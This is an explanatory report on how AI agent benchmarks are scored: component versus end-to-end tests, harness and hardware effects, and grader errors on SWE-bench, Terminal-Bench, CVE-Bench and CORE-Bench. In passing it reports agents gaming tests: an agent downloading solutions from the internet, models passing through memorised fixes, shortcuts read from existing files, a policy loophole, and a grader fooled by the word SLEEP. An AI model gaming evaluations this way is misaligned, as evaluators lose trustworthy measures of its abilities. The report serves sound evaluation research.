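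| Model | Acceptable next turns, before → after | Exact tool calls, before → after | Completed workflows, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2% → 50.7% | 3.6% → 13.9% | 0 → 3 of 77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.1% → 54.6% | 5.4% → 18.1% | 0 → 8 of 77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.1% → 41.1% | 3.0% → 0.0% | 0 → 0 of 77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.5% → 44.5% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 0 → 0 of 77 |

All four models improved by 17 to 22 points on the next-turn test. Two of them still completed no workflows, and the best completed 8 of 77. When success also required a language model to judge that the replay had met the customer's goal without breaking the policy, no model succeeded in any workflow.

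Compounding errors explain much of this gap. The median conversation has six decisions, and if each independently had a 54.6% chance of success, all six would succeed less than 3% of the time. A next-turn score of about 50% was therefore too low for complete workflows, even though a 20-point gain looks impressive.

The average also obscured the results for tool calls, which mattered most. Replies outnumber tool calls by more than two to one, and training helped mainly with replies. Acceptable replies rose by 25 points on average, and acceptable tool calls by only 6. The next-turn gain had no visible relation to the number of workflows completed. Gemma 3 4B gained 21 points and completed none, while Qwen3 14B gained 17.5 and completed the most. Gains in exact tool calls matched workflow completion much more closely. The two models that improved by 10 points or more on exact tool calls were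 also the only ones that completed any workflows.

With only four models, that agreement could be a coincidence. It also arises partly because the replay test uses the same exact matching. Exact matching can reject valid calls, and the simulated customer follows a fixed script, so the replay may underestimate what the agents could do with real customers. The study is good evidence that an average over turns can rise while complete workflows keep failing, but the figure of 8 in 77 is weak evidence of how stronger agents would perform, because the models tested are far smaller than the leading ones.

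### When a better part did help

Improvements in a component sometimes carry over to the whole agent. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate tools and written procedures for agents, and describes two cases that involve search. In ToolRet, a benchmark for finding the right tool in a large collection, training the search component improved both its rankings and the success of the agents that used it. Capability Pages added text about what each capability does not cover, which improved recall among the top ten results for every search method tested. Average success on complete tasks rose by 3.62 percentage points, with the same agents in both conditions.

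Both studies replaced one part, kept the agent that used it unchanged, and measured results on complete tasks, so they are much better evidence than a comparison between two whole products. But they do not show that better ranking alone caused the improvement. In Capability Pages, the extra text might also have helped the agents use what they found, and the study did not separate the two effects.

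Beating a weaker component also doesn't show that a component is worth having. Zhang notes that one search method can beat another even when the agent would do better with no search at all. Even a perfect component may add little. In the earlier comparison of searches with an ideal document, perfect retrieval would have gained GPT-5.4 only about half a point. Developers who want to know whether to keep a component need to run the agent without it as well.

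### Evidence that a component test predicts the whole

One successful replacement shows only that that change helped. To show that the component test predicts success on complete tasks, developers need to try many changes, including some that lower the component score, and find that task results rise and fall with it. The shop could run the same refund conversations with twelve versions of its policy search, ranging from poor to excellent. If completion rises and falls with recall, recall is a useful guide within that range. If completion stops improving once recall passes 90%, further work on the search would be wasted.

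A relationship that developers find in old results may not hold for new ones. They can check it more strongly by writing down a prediction for the next version before running the complete tasks. The prediction should be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that completion will stay the same as last time. With Laskar and colleagues' four models, a prediction that a larger next-turn gain would bring more completed workflows would have been wrong for Gemma 3 4B.

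Comparing many models is easier, but it can make almost any component test seem to predict how well the whole agent works. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so their scores on unrelated skills rise together. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 is more informative than a trend across several years of models, because the two models had about equal component scores. A component test is useful if it can explain differences in whole-agent performance between models of similar general ability.

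Such experiments need many trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 70% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 1,250 independent conversations with each version. Running the same customer scenarios with both versions can reduce that number, because differences in scenario difficulty then matter less. Ten runs per version, the number AISI could afford on its 100-million-token range, would be far too few to detect a five-point improvement.

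Evaluators also have to recheck the relationship between component scores and the whole agent's performance when the agent changes. A new model may reach the ceiling of the component test, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's longest challenges, or complete the task without using the component.

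## What does an end-to-end score reveal, and what does it hide?

An end-to-end benchmark measures an agent's performance on complete tasks, so evaluators do not have to infer it from component scores. Terminal-Bench, one of the best known, uses command-line tasks. Agents' Last Exam uses longer tasks drawn from professional work in 55 fields, including law and manufacturing.

### From a clean environment to a final check

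The research organisation Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, an environment and a test script. The agent might have to repair a code repository or set up a web server. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also lists a reference solution, which shows that the task is solvable, and limits on time, memory and processing power.

Each trial starts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with the task's files and software already installed. The agent reads the instruction and issues commands until it stops or runs out of time. The test script then checks the state of the container. According to the data company Snorkel AI, the script does not check the agent's commands or intermediate steps. It also grades trials that ran out of time, and about 12% of those pass. The agent's score is the share of tasks it solves, usually averaged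 over five attempts at each.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 industry experts, who contributed projects they had already completed. A program prepares a virtual machine in a fixed starting state. The agent can read the input files and use the installed software, but it can write only to an output folder and can't see the reference answers. The agent has at most five hours, and then the same program scores its output from 0 to 1. If the task is to program a cutting machine, for instance, the grader first checks that the tool won't collide with anything, then measures the part's accuracy.

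The same agent can get very different scores on different benchmarks, or on different versions of one benchmark, so a score is hard to interpret without the benchmark's name and version. OpenAI's harness Codex with the model GPT-5.5 solved 82% of Terminal-Bench's tasks but earned full credit on only 24% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Anthropic's harness Claude Code with the model Fable 5 scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has a new, harder set of tasks.

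### Failures between the parts

The main argument for end-to-end tests is that they catch failures that separate tests of the parts would miss. Suppose the refund agent's decision step gives amounts in dollars, while its payment tool expects cents. Both pass their own tests, but a customer owed $60 receives 60 cents.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a fault of this kind. Claude Code crashed because some task environments lacked a standard package of system utilities. Claude Code worked elsewhere, and other harnesses could run the tasks, so the fault appeared only when Claude Code ran in those environments. Buchanan and colleagues report that the Chinese company Z.ai fixed this and similar problems in the environments, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The benchmark was at fault here, but a company that installs an agent on its own servers can run into the same problem.

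End-to-end tests also let the agent choose its method. In a Terminal-Bench task about fitting a statistical model, some agents install the usual data-science libraries, while others write the mathematics from scratch. Either approach can pass a check of the final state. In Agents' Last Exam, 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, but agents did much of this work with scripts and typed commands. They can still earn full credit if the files are correct. Sun and colleagues see this reliance on scripts partly as a weakness, because agents that lack specialist knowledge fall back on improvised ones.

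This freedom extends to routes that break the rules, as with the "corrupt successes" on tau-bench.

### One model in nine harnesses

An end-to-end score measures the model and its harness together. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) list nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its score ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness, a difference of 21.8 points. Gorinova and colleagues consider this gap comparable to the one between model generations.

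They work at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that the software around the model matters. Their figures match the leaderboard, though. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench* page, a partial copy of the leaderboard made on 27 April 2026, gives the same numbers for eight of the nine harnesses. It omits the ninth, Claude Code, which ranked 40th, because it lists few entries below rank 30.

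But neither end of the range is a reliable measure of harness quality. The Terminal-Bench team found that ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet in several trials, and changed those scores to zero. The team didn't name the model, so it is unclear whether this affected the 79.8%. Claude Code's low result came partly from faulty tasks. When Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained about 12 points, more than any other agent in the comparison. Without ForgeCode and Claude Code, the range narrows to 12.4 points, from 62.9% to 75.3%.

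The leaderboard for version 2.1 allows a cleaner comparison, because the Terminal-Bench team ran every entry itself. In July 2026 it had results for six models both in their developer's own harness and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
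| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

These differences are much smaller than 21.8 points, but they can still change a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro in Google's harness but 4 points lower in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so either result could be due to chance.

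Agents' Last Exam estimates that the choice of model produced about three times as much variation as the choice among well-built harnesses. GPT-5.5 earned full credit on 19.1% to 24.0% of tasks across five harnesses, while 14 models in a single harness ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%. Some of those models were weak, so someone choosing among the best few would see smaller differences, and the choice of harness could then determine how they rank.

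Some of the harness effect comes from speed. With the standard time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the difference disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed trials had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code.

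A score under a tight time limit therefore mixes ability with speed. This is reasonable for the refund agent, since a customer is waiting. For an overnight job, such a score could lead a company to reject a slow agent that would have finished by morning. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, allows eight hours for every task, and the leading models rarely or never run out of time.

### The same agent on a bigger computer

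Memory limits can change a score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that began when the company's Terminal-Bench results didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, while the official system allowed containers to exceed them briefly.

Anthropic ran the same model and harness on the same tasks with six resource settings, from strict limits to none. The score was 6 points higher without limits than with strict ones. The rise had two causes, which showed up at different settings:

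| Resources | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strict limit | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was helping agents solve tasks. In the statistical-model task, agents that install large libraries run out of memory under tight limits before they write any of the solution, while agents that write the mathematics themselves do not. The score therefore favours economical methods when the limit is strict and good use of a large computer when it is loose.

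The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match. By that standard, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Fable 5 are tied at the top of the table above, since they are only 0.3 points apart.

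The order of agents on a long leaderboard is more stable than their scores. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents before and after the 28 tasks were repaired. Some scores changed by as much as 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Buchanan led the repair, so she was partly checking her own work.

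### A yes or no after hours of work

A trial in Agents' Last Exam takes from tens of minutes to hours, and the full-pass rate reduces it to a yes or a no. Information theory gives the average amount of information in such a result, in bits, as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of a pass. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A task that the agent passes half the time gives one bit per trial, and a task with a 24% chance gives 0.8. At 1%, the figure is 0.08, so a very hard benchmark teaches developers little per trial, as does a very easy one.

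The refund task has five steps. If each is equally likely to have caused a failure, identifying the faulty step takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, but a single pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit.

Repeating an end-to-end test doesn't identify which change made an agent worse. Suppose the shop changes the agent's policy search, its prompt and its payment tool in the same week, and completion falls from 75% to 70%. The score shows that something got worse, but to find out what, the developers have to undo each change separately and test again. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 1,250 conversations per version, so testing three more versions takes about 3,750. Even then, the developers may not find the cause if two of the changes do harm only in combination.

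Gorinova and colleagues argue that developers without component tests end up guessing which part to remove. They would keep end-to-end scores, which they accept as the better reflection of real use, but want at least one component measure beside each score. They also want leaderboards to record the harness version and the environment. Their company would benefit from such tests, but the argument holds regardless, because one verdict contains so little information.

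The transcript contains far more information than the verdict. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and far fewer from poor execution. This suggests that developers should focus on specialist knowledge rather than better tools, which they could not have learned from the agent's full-pass rate of 13.2%. But somebody has to read or classify the transcripts to find this out, and automatic methods for tracing failures are still unreliable on naturally occurring ones.

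### Credit for unfinished work

Partial credit gives testers more information from each trial. They can award it for milestones, which are intermediate states such as "found the order", or with a rubric, which is a list of weighted requirements.

Milestones are most useful when hardly any agents finish the task. On AISI's simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack but averaged 16 of the 32 steps. A pass-or-fail score would have given it zero, the same as a model that got stuck at the second step.

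PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics break this work down into 8,316 requirements, arranged in a tree where each part's score is the weighted average of its subparts' scores. Some requirements cover whether the agent wrote the right code, some whether the code runs, and some whether the results match the paper's. An agent can therefore earn points for many pieces of plausible code without reproducing any of the paper's results.

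Suppose the shop awards its refund agent 20 points for each of five steps: finding the order, reading the policy, deciding, paying and replying. Agent A completes all five steps in 70 of 100 conversations and fails before earning any points in the other 30, so it averages 70 points. Agent B completes every step except paying in all 100 conversations, so it averages 80 points and ranks above Agent A without having refunded anyone.

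Agents' Last Exam reports both the share of tasks with full credit and the average score, which includes partial credit. The next table compares GPT-5.5 in Codex and in ALE-Claw, a simple harness that Sun and colleagues wrote:

| Group of tasks | Codex, full credit | Codex, average score | ALE-Claw, full credit | ALE-Claw, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% | 32.8% | 67.4% |
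| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% | 23.6% | 41.1% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 12.8% |

On the Near-Term tasks, Codex finished more tasks, but ALE-Claw had the higher average score. The differences are small enough to be chance, so the table is better evidence of how much the two measures differ than of which harness is better. On the hardest tasks, Codex averaged 11.2% without finishing any. A reader who saw only that average might think the agent could do about a ninth of this work unaided.

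Some benchmarks limit the problem by giving partial credit only if the agent meets basic requirements. The most common scoring rule in Agents' Last Exam sets the score to zero if the output fails a precondition, such as the file opening without an error. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a similar rule for the company's coding-agent benchmark, in which a solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that a software project's maintainer would treat as a reason to reject it. Under a rule like this, agent B would score zero as long as it paid nobody.

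Another weakness of milestones is that they are based on a particular route through the task. An agent that finishes by a different route will miss some of them, so a completed task should earn full credit even if the agent skipped milestones. For unfinished tasks, the shop can check its old results to see whether versions of the agent that reached a milestone more often also completed more refunds. If they didn't, the shop is giving points for activity without progress.

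### When the result is still changing

A grader usually checks the outcome as soon as the agent stops, but some effects happen later. A payment provider may accept a refund request at once and process it after the conversation has ended. A grader that checks before then will find no refund and record a failure.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the payment tool doesn't respond in time, so the harness sends the request again. When the agent stops, the database shows one refund of $60, so the grader passes the run. A minute later the first request also goes through, and the customer receives $120 in total.

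Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, call a result final when no later event can change it. They replayed fixed sequences of tool calls in which a service applied a change after a delay of 0 to 250 milliseconds. All 150 trials with a delay counted as failures when the grader checked immediately and as successes when it waited for the change to finish, even though the agent's behaviour was the same. Because they chose the delays themselves, the experiment shows that checking too early can distort a score, but it can't show how often this happens in real benchmarks.

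Their remedy starts with stating the outcome precisely. "The agent submitted a refund", "the refund arrived within 24 hours" and "the refund arrived eventually" are different outcomes, and a check at the end of the conversation can establish only the first. For the others, the grader has to wait, or cancel the pending operation and confirm that the cancellation worked. If it can do neither, it should report the trial as unresolved. The shop would also need a record of every request still open when the agent stopped, because the transcript shows that the agent asked for a refund but not what happened afterwards.

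Late effects can also carry over into the next trial. When two trials in the experiment shared the same service, the first changed the result of the second in 150 of 200 pairs. This never happened when each trial had its own storage, or when the testers waited for the first trial's operations to finish and then reset the service. Resetting before those operations finish doesn't help, because a pending change can arrive after the reset. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a case from AISI's cyber tests in which an agent left behind instructions and files that agents in later trials found and used.

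They also reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks. Eight clearly explained how they reset the environment or why they kept its state. None gave a full rule for operations that were unfinished when the agent stopped. Six didn't mention them, two covered them partly, and the other two, including tau-bench, don't need a rule because every tool call finishes before the agent continues. Only one person did the review, and private test systems may have safeguards that the documents leave out.

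### Average success and consistency

Spillover between trials also makes pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, unreliable, because its simple formula is valid only if the attempts are independent. Even when trials are separated, an average score can fail to show how consistent an agent is. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents repeatedly, and one agent solved about a third of its tasks per attempt but fewer than half that many in every one of five attempts.

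How much consistency matters depends on how the agent is used. Suppose the shop has 1,000 customers with ten kinds of request, 100 of each. One agent always handles nine kinds correctly and always fails on the tenth. Another succeeds 90% of the time on every kind. Both fail 100 customers, but the first agent's average pass^5 is 90% and the second's is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With the first agent, the shop can send the tenth kind of request to its staff. The second agent's failures are spread over all ten kinds, so the shop can't identify them by type of request.

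Terminal-Bench's leaderboard reports the average over five attempts, which doesn't distinguish between these agents, but the number of successes on each task would. Since version 4.0, the team has used these counts to decide which tasks to drop. A task that every model in the latest generation solves five times out of five no longer helps to rank them. Dropping such tasks makes sense for a leaderboard, but the shop has a reason to keep them in its own tests, because a new version of its agent could start to fail at simple refunds that the old one always got right.

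## How often do end-to-end graders give the wrong verdict?

A grader can reject a correct solution (a false failure), which makes the agent look worse than it is, or accept a wrong one (a false pass), which makes the agent look better than it is.

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share s of its attempts. If the grader rejects a share f of the correct solutions and accepts a share g of the wrong ones, the measured score is

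s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

For example, the refund agent's grader might reject 10% of correct refunds and accept 20% of wrong ones:

| True success rate | Measured score | Wrong verdicts per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 19 |
| 70% | 69% | 13 |
| 95% | 86.5% | 10.5 |

At a true success rate of 70%, the measured score is almost right even though 13 of every 100 verdicts are wrong, because the false passes and false failures nearly cancel. False passes matter most for weak agents, but strong agents are affected more by false failures, and even a perfect agent would score only 90% with this grader.

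### The hidden tests in SWE-bench

Much of the evidence on wrong verdicts comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark. Each task is based on an issue that a user reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch.

The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. The first set, which failed before the developer's fix, is meant to check that the agent's patch resolves the issue. The second set, which passed before the fix, is meant to check that the patch broke nothing else. If any test in either set fails, the agent fails the task.

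Developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix can fail them even if it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) illustrates this with the task pylint-4551. It concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. A user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. If the code marks the variable "a" as text, the diagram should show "a : String".

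The developer who fixed this added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The name appears nowhere in the issue. An agent could put the same logic in a function with another name, or extend an existing function, and produce exactly the diagram the user wanted. But when the test file tries to import `get_annotation`, Python stops with an error before running any checks in that file, and the grader records a failure.

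OpenAI calls such tests "narrow" because they accept only one way of writing the solution. It calls tests "wide" if they check behaviour that the task description leaves out. For example, in sympy-18199, the original developer fixed three issues at once, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### Two audits and a withdrawn recommendation

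OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI's audit, published on 23 February 2026, covered the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% and too wide in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other problems.

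OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to make them reveal what they remembered. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recited much of the task's description and the developer's fix. Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change along with the comment above it, word for word.

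A patch that a model remembers may work perfectly, so contamination doesn't necessarily make the grader's verdict wrong, but the pass is poor evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug. Contamination can also help a model get past a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model without that memory could write an equally good fix and fail the tests.

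The examples prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks or solutions. They don't show how many points this added to each model's score, because OpenAI published selected cases and not the number of tasks each model could recall.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a different set of projects. Its contamination test had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified. The recommendation lasted until July 2026, when OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a similar audit of Pro's 731 public tasks.

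In the July audit, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the instructions asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two.

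Agents can pass broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on Pro, so if only 70% of the tasks were sound, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept incomplete work. An agent can also pass an overly strict test by guessing, remembering or copying the expected solution.

Outsiders can't check the individual verdicts in either audit because OpenAI published only its overall findings (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Ganhotra also notes that AI companies still report scores on these benchmarks, with footnotes about memorisation, and argues that every leaderboard should publish a record of its audits.

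A later repair of Pro supports OpenAI's general conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and dropped 89. Its authors work at Scale AI, which built the original benchmark, and at Reflection AI. The 480 repaired or dropped tasks overstate how many had wrong verdicts, because in 223 of them the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as limiting which tests the grader runs. In 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions didn't state.

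One of those tasks asked the agent to list the applications on a Mac. The agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", so no agent had solved the task. Once Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the instructions, all five agents they tested solved it. To check such repairs, they had an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution write a fix from the new instructions alone. On the repaired benchmark, the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Models may still have memorized some of the fixes during training, and repairing the grader cannot prevent that.

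### Patches that pass but shouldn't

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false passes by using language models to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They first added tests for code that the original tests never ran. Then they generated subtly wrong patches that still passed, and wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that the original grader had accepted from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

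In one task, the software had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they fail when the password is a number. Yu and colleagues' description of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a critic could call the new test too strict. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a stronger test has caught a careless patch or added an unstated requirement.

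A patch that resolves the issue may still not be good enough for the project to accept. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these patches had passed the grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they weren't told whether a patch came from a person or a model. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

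The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, the human baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept for 34% of issues scores 50%. On this measure, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The researchers conclude that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Some of those rejections were false passes, because the patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for poor style, which the benchmark's tests don't cover. The 24-point gap between passing the tests and being accepted includes both kinds of rejection, so it is probably larger than the rate of false passes.

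The researchers also warn against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and current models may do better. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally have.

### Why estimates of false failures differ

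The same maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues. The grader had rejected a valid patch in only one of those issues (3.7%), which seems to contradict OpenAI's 59.4%. Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives an estimate between the two, with 5% to 10% of tasks flawed.

Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks each group examined. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved, the figure is 10%. OpenAI's 59.4% also applies only to hard tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark if none of the tasks outside the audit is flawed.

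In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) avoided this problem by checking every task. They gave two language models the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overly strict only if both answers were no. On tasks that human reviewers had already classified, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones.

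| Estimate | Tasks examined | Flawed, of those examined | Flawed, of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that the top five agents all failed | 35% | 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 23% | 23% |

Aggarwal and Hu flagged overly strict tests in 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, but in only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the agents had solved. False failures are therefore unlikely on a typical task but common on the tasks that the best agents still fail, and those tasks determine which agent leads the ranking.

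Different samples don't fully explain the spread, since estimates for the whole benchmark still range from 5% to 23%. The reviewers also used different standards. The maintainers judged whether they would accept the patch, so they could reject one that solved the issue but was badly written, and would not count that as a false failure. Their sample was also small and not random. With one case in 27, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%.

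A flawed task produces a false failure only if an agent submits a correct patch that the tests reject. To estimate how often this happened, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests in the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed. They treat this as an upper limit, because a looser test can also accept wrong patches. When they forced the model to loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

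This study and Yu and colleagues' both examined the top 30 agents, though perhaps not exactly the same ones. If both counts are right, about 2,200 of the 15,000 verdicts (30 agents on 500 tasks) were false passes and 1,300 were false failures, so the grader was wrong about 23% of the time. Correcting both kinds of error would lower the average score by only about 6 points, because they partly cancel out. These estimates are rough, since both studies relied on tests that language models wrote or edited.

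### Wrong verdicts in other benchmarks

Coding benchmarks are not unusual in this respect. Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. Besides tau-bench, where an agent could pass many airline tasks by doing nothing, three other benchmarks had faults that changed scores greatly:

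| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Write fast programs for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the size or memory layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attack vulnerable websites | The grader accepts signs of an attack that didn't work | 33 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Use a web browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, so the checks no longer work | 28 points too low |

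CVE-Bench's grader had two bugs. One kind of attack uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause, and the length of the delay reveals information. The grader searched the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran the command. In another attack, the agent has to make the website contact a forbidden server. The agent could pass by contacting that server directly, without attacking the website. Zhu and colleagues found this bug because agents passed this part suspiciously often.

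The OSWorld fault arose because the grader looked for particular elements on live web pages. When those pages changed, 13 of the 46 browser tasks stopped working. A grader that is accurate at release can therefore become inaccurate if it depends on something outside the test environment.

### The CORE-Bench correction

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun the code from a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), written by the benchmark's developers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Changing the harness raised it to 78%, and correcting the grading added the other 17 points.

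To allow for results that vary from run to run, the developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range that these runs predicted. But some programs give the same result every time, so the accepted range was a single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 when the grader expected 96.124991. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The developers checked eight such tasks by hand and marked all of the agent's answers correct. They also removed a task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

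These errors went unnoticed when the best agents scored about 20%, because most attempts failed before the agent produced an answer the grader could wrongly reject. As agents improve, real failures become rarer, and grading errors make up a larger share of the recorded failures.

The December correction addressed false failures, which raised the score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later examined successful runs too. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer the agent could read from an existing file without running the code. On their corrected 39-task version, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 89.7%. The difference from the earlier 95% could be due to chance or to the ten new tasks they added, so it doesn't show how many earlier passes were undeserved.

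### When the right verdict is unclear

The airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole is harder to classify. From the customer's point of view, the verdict was a false failure. The airline might disagree, since it presumably wrote its rules to prevent such changes.

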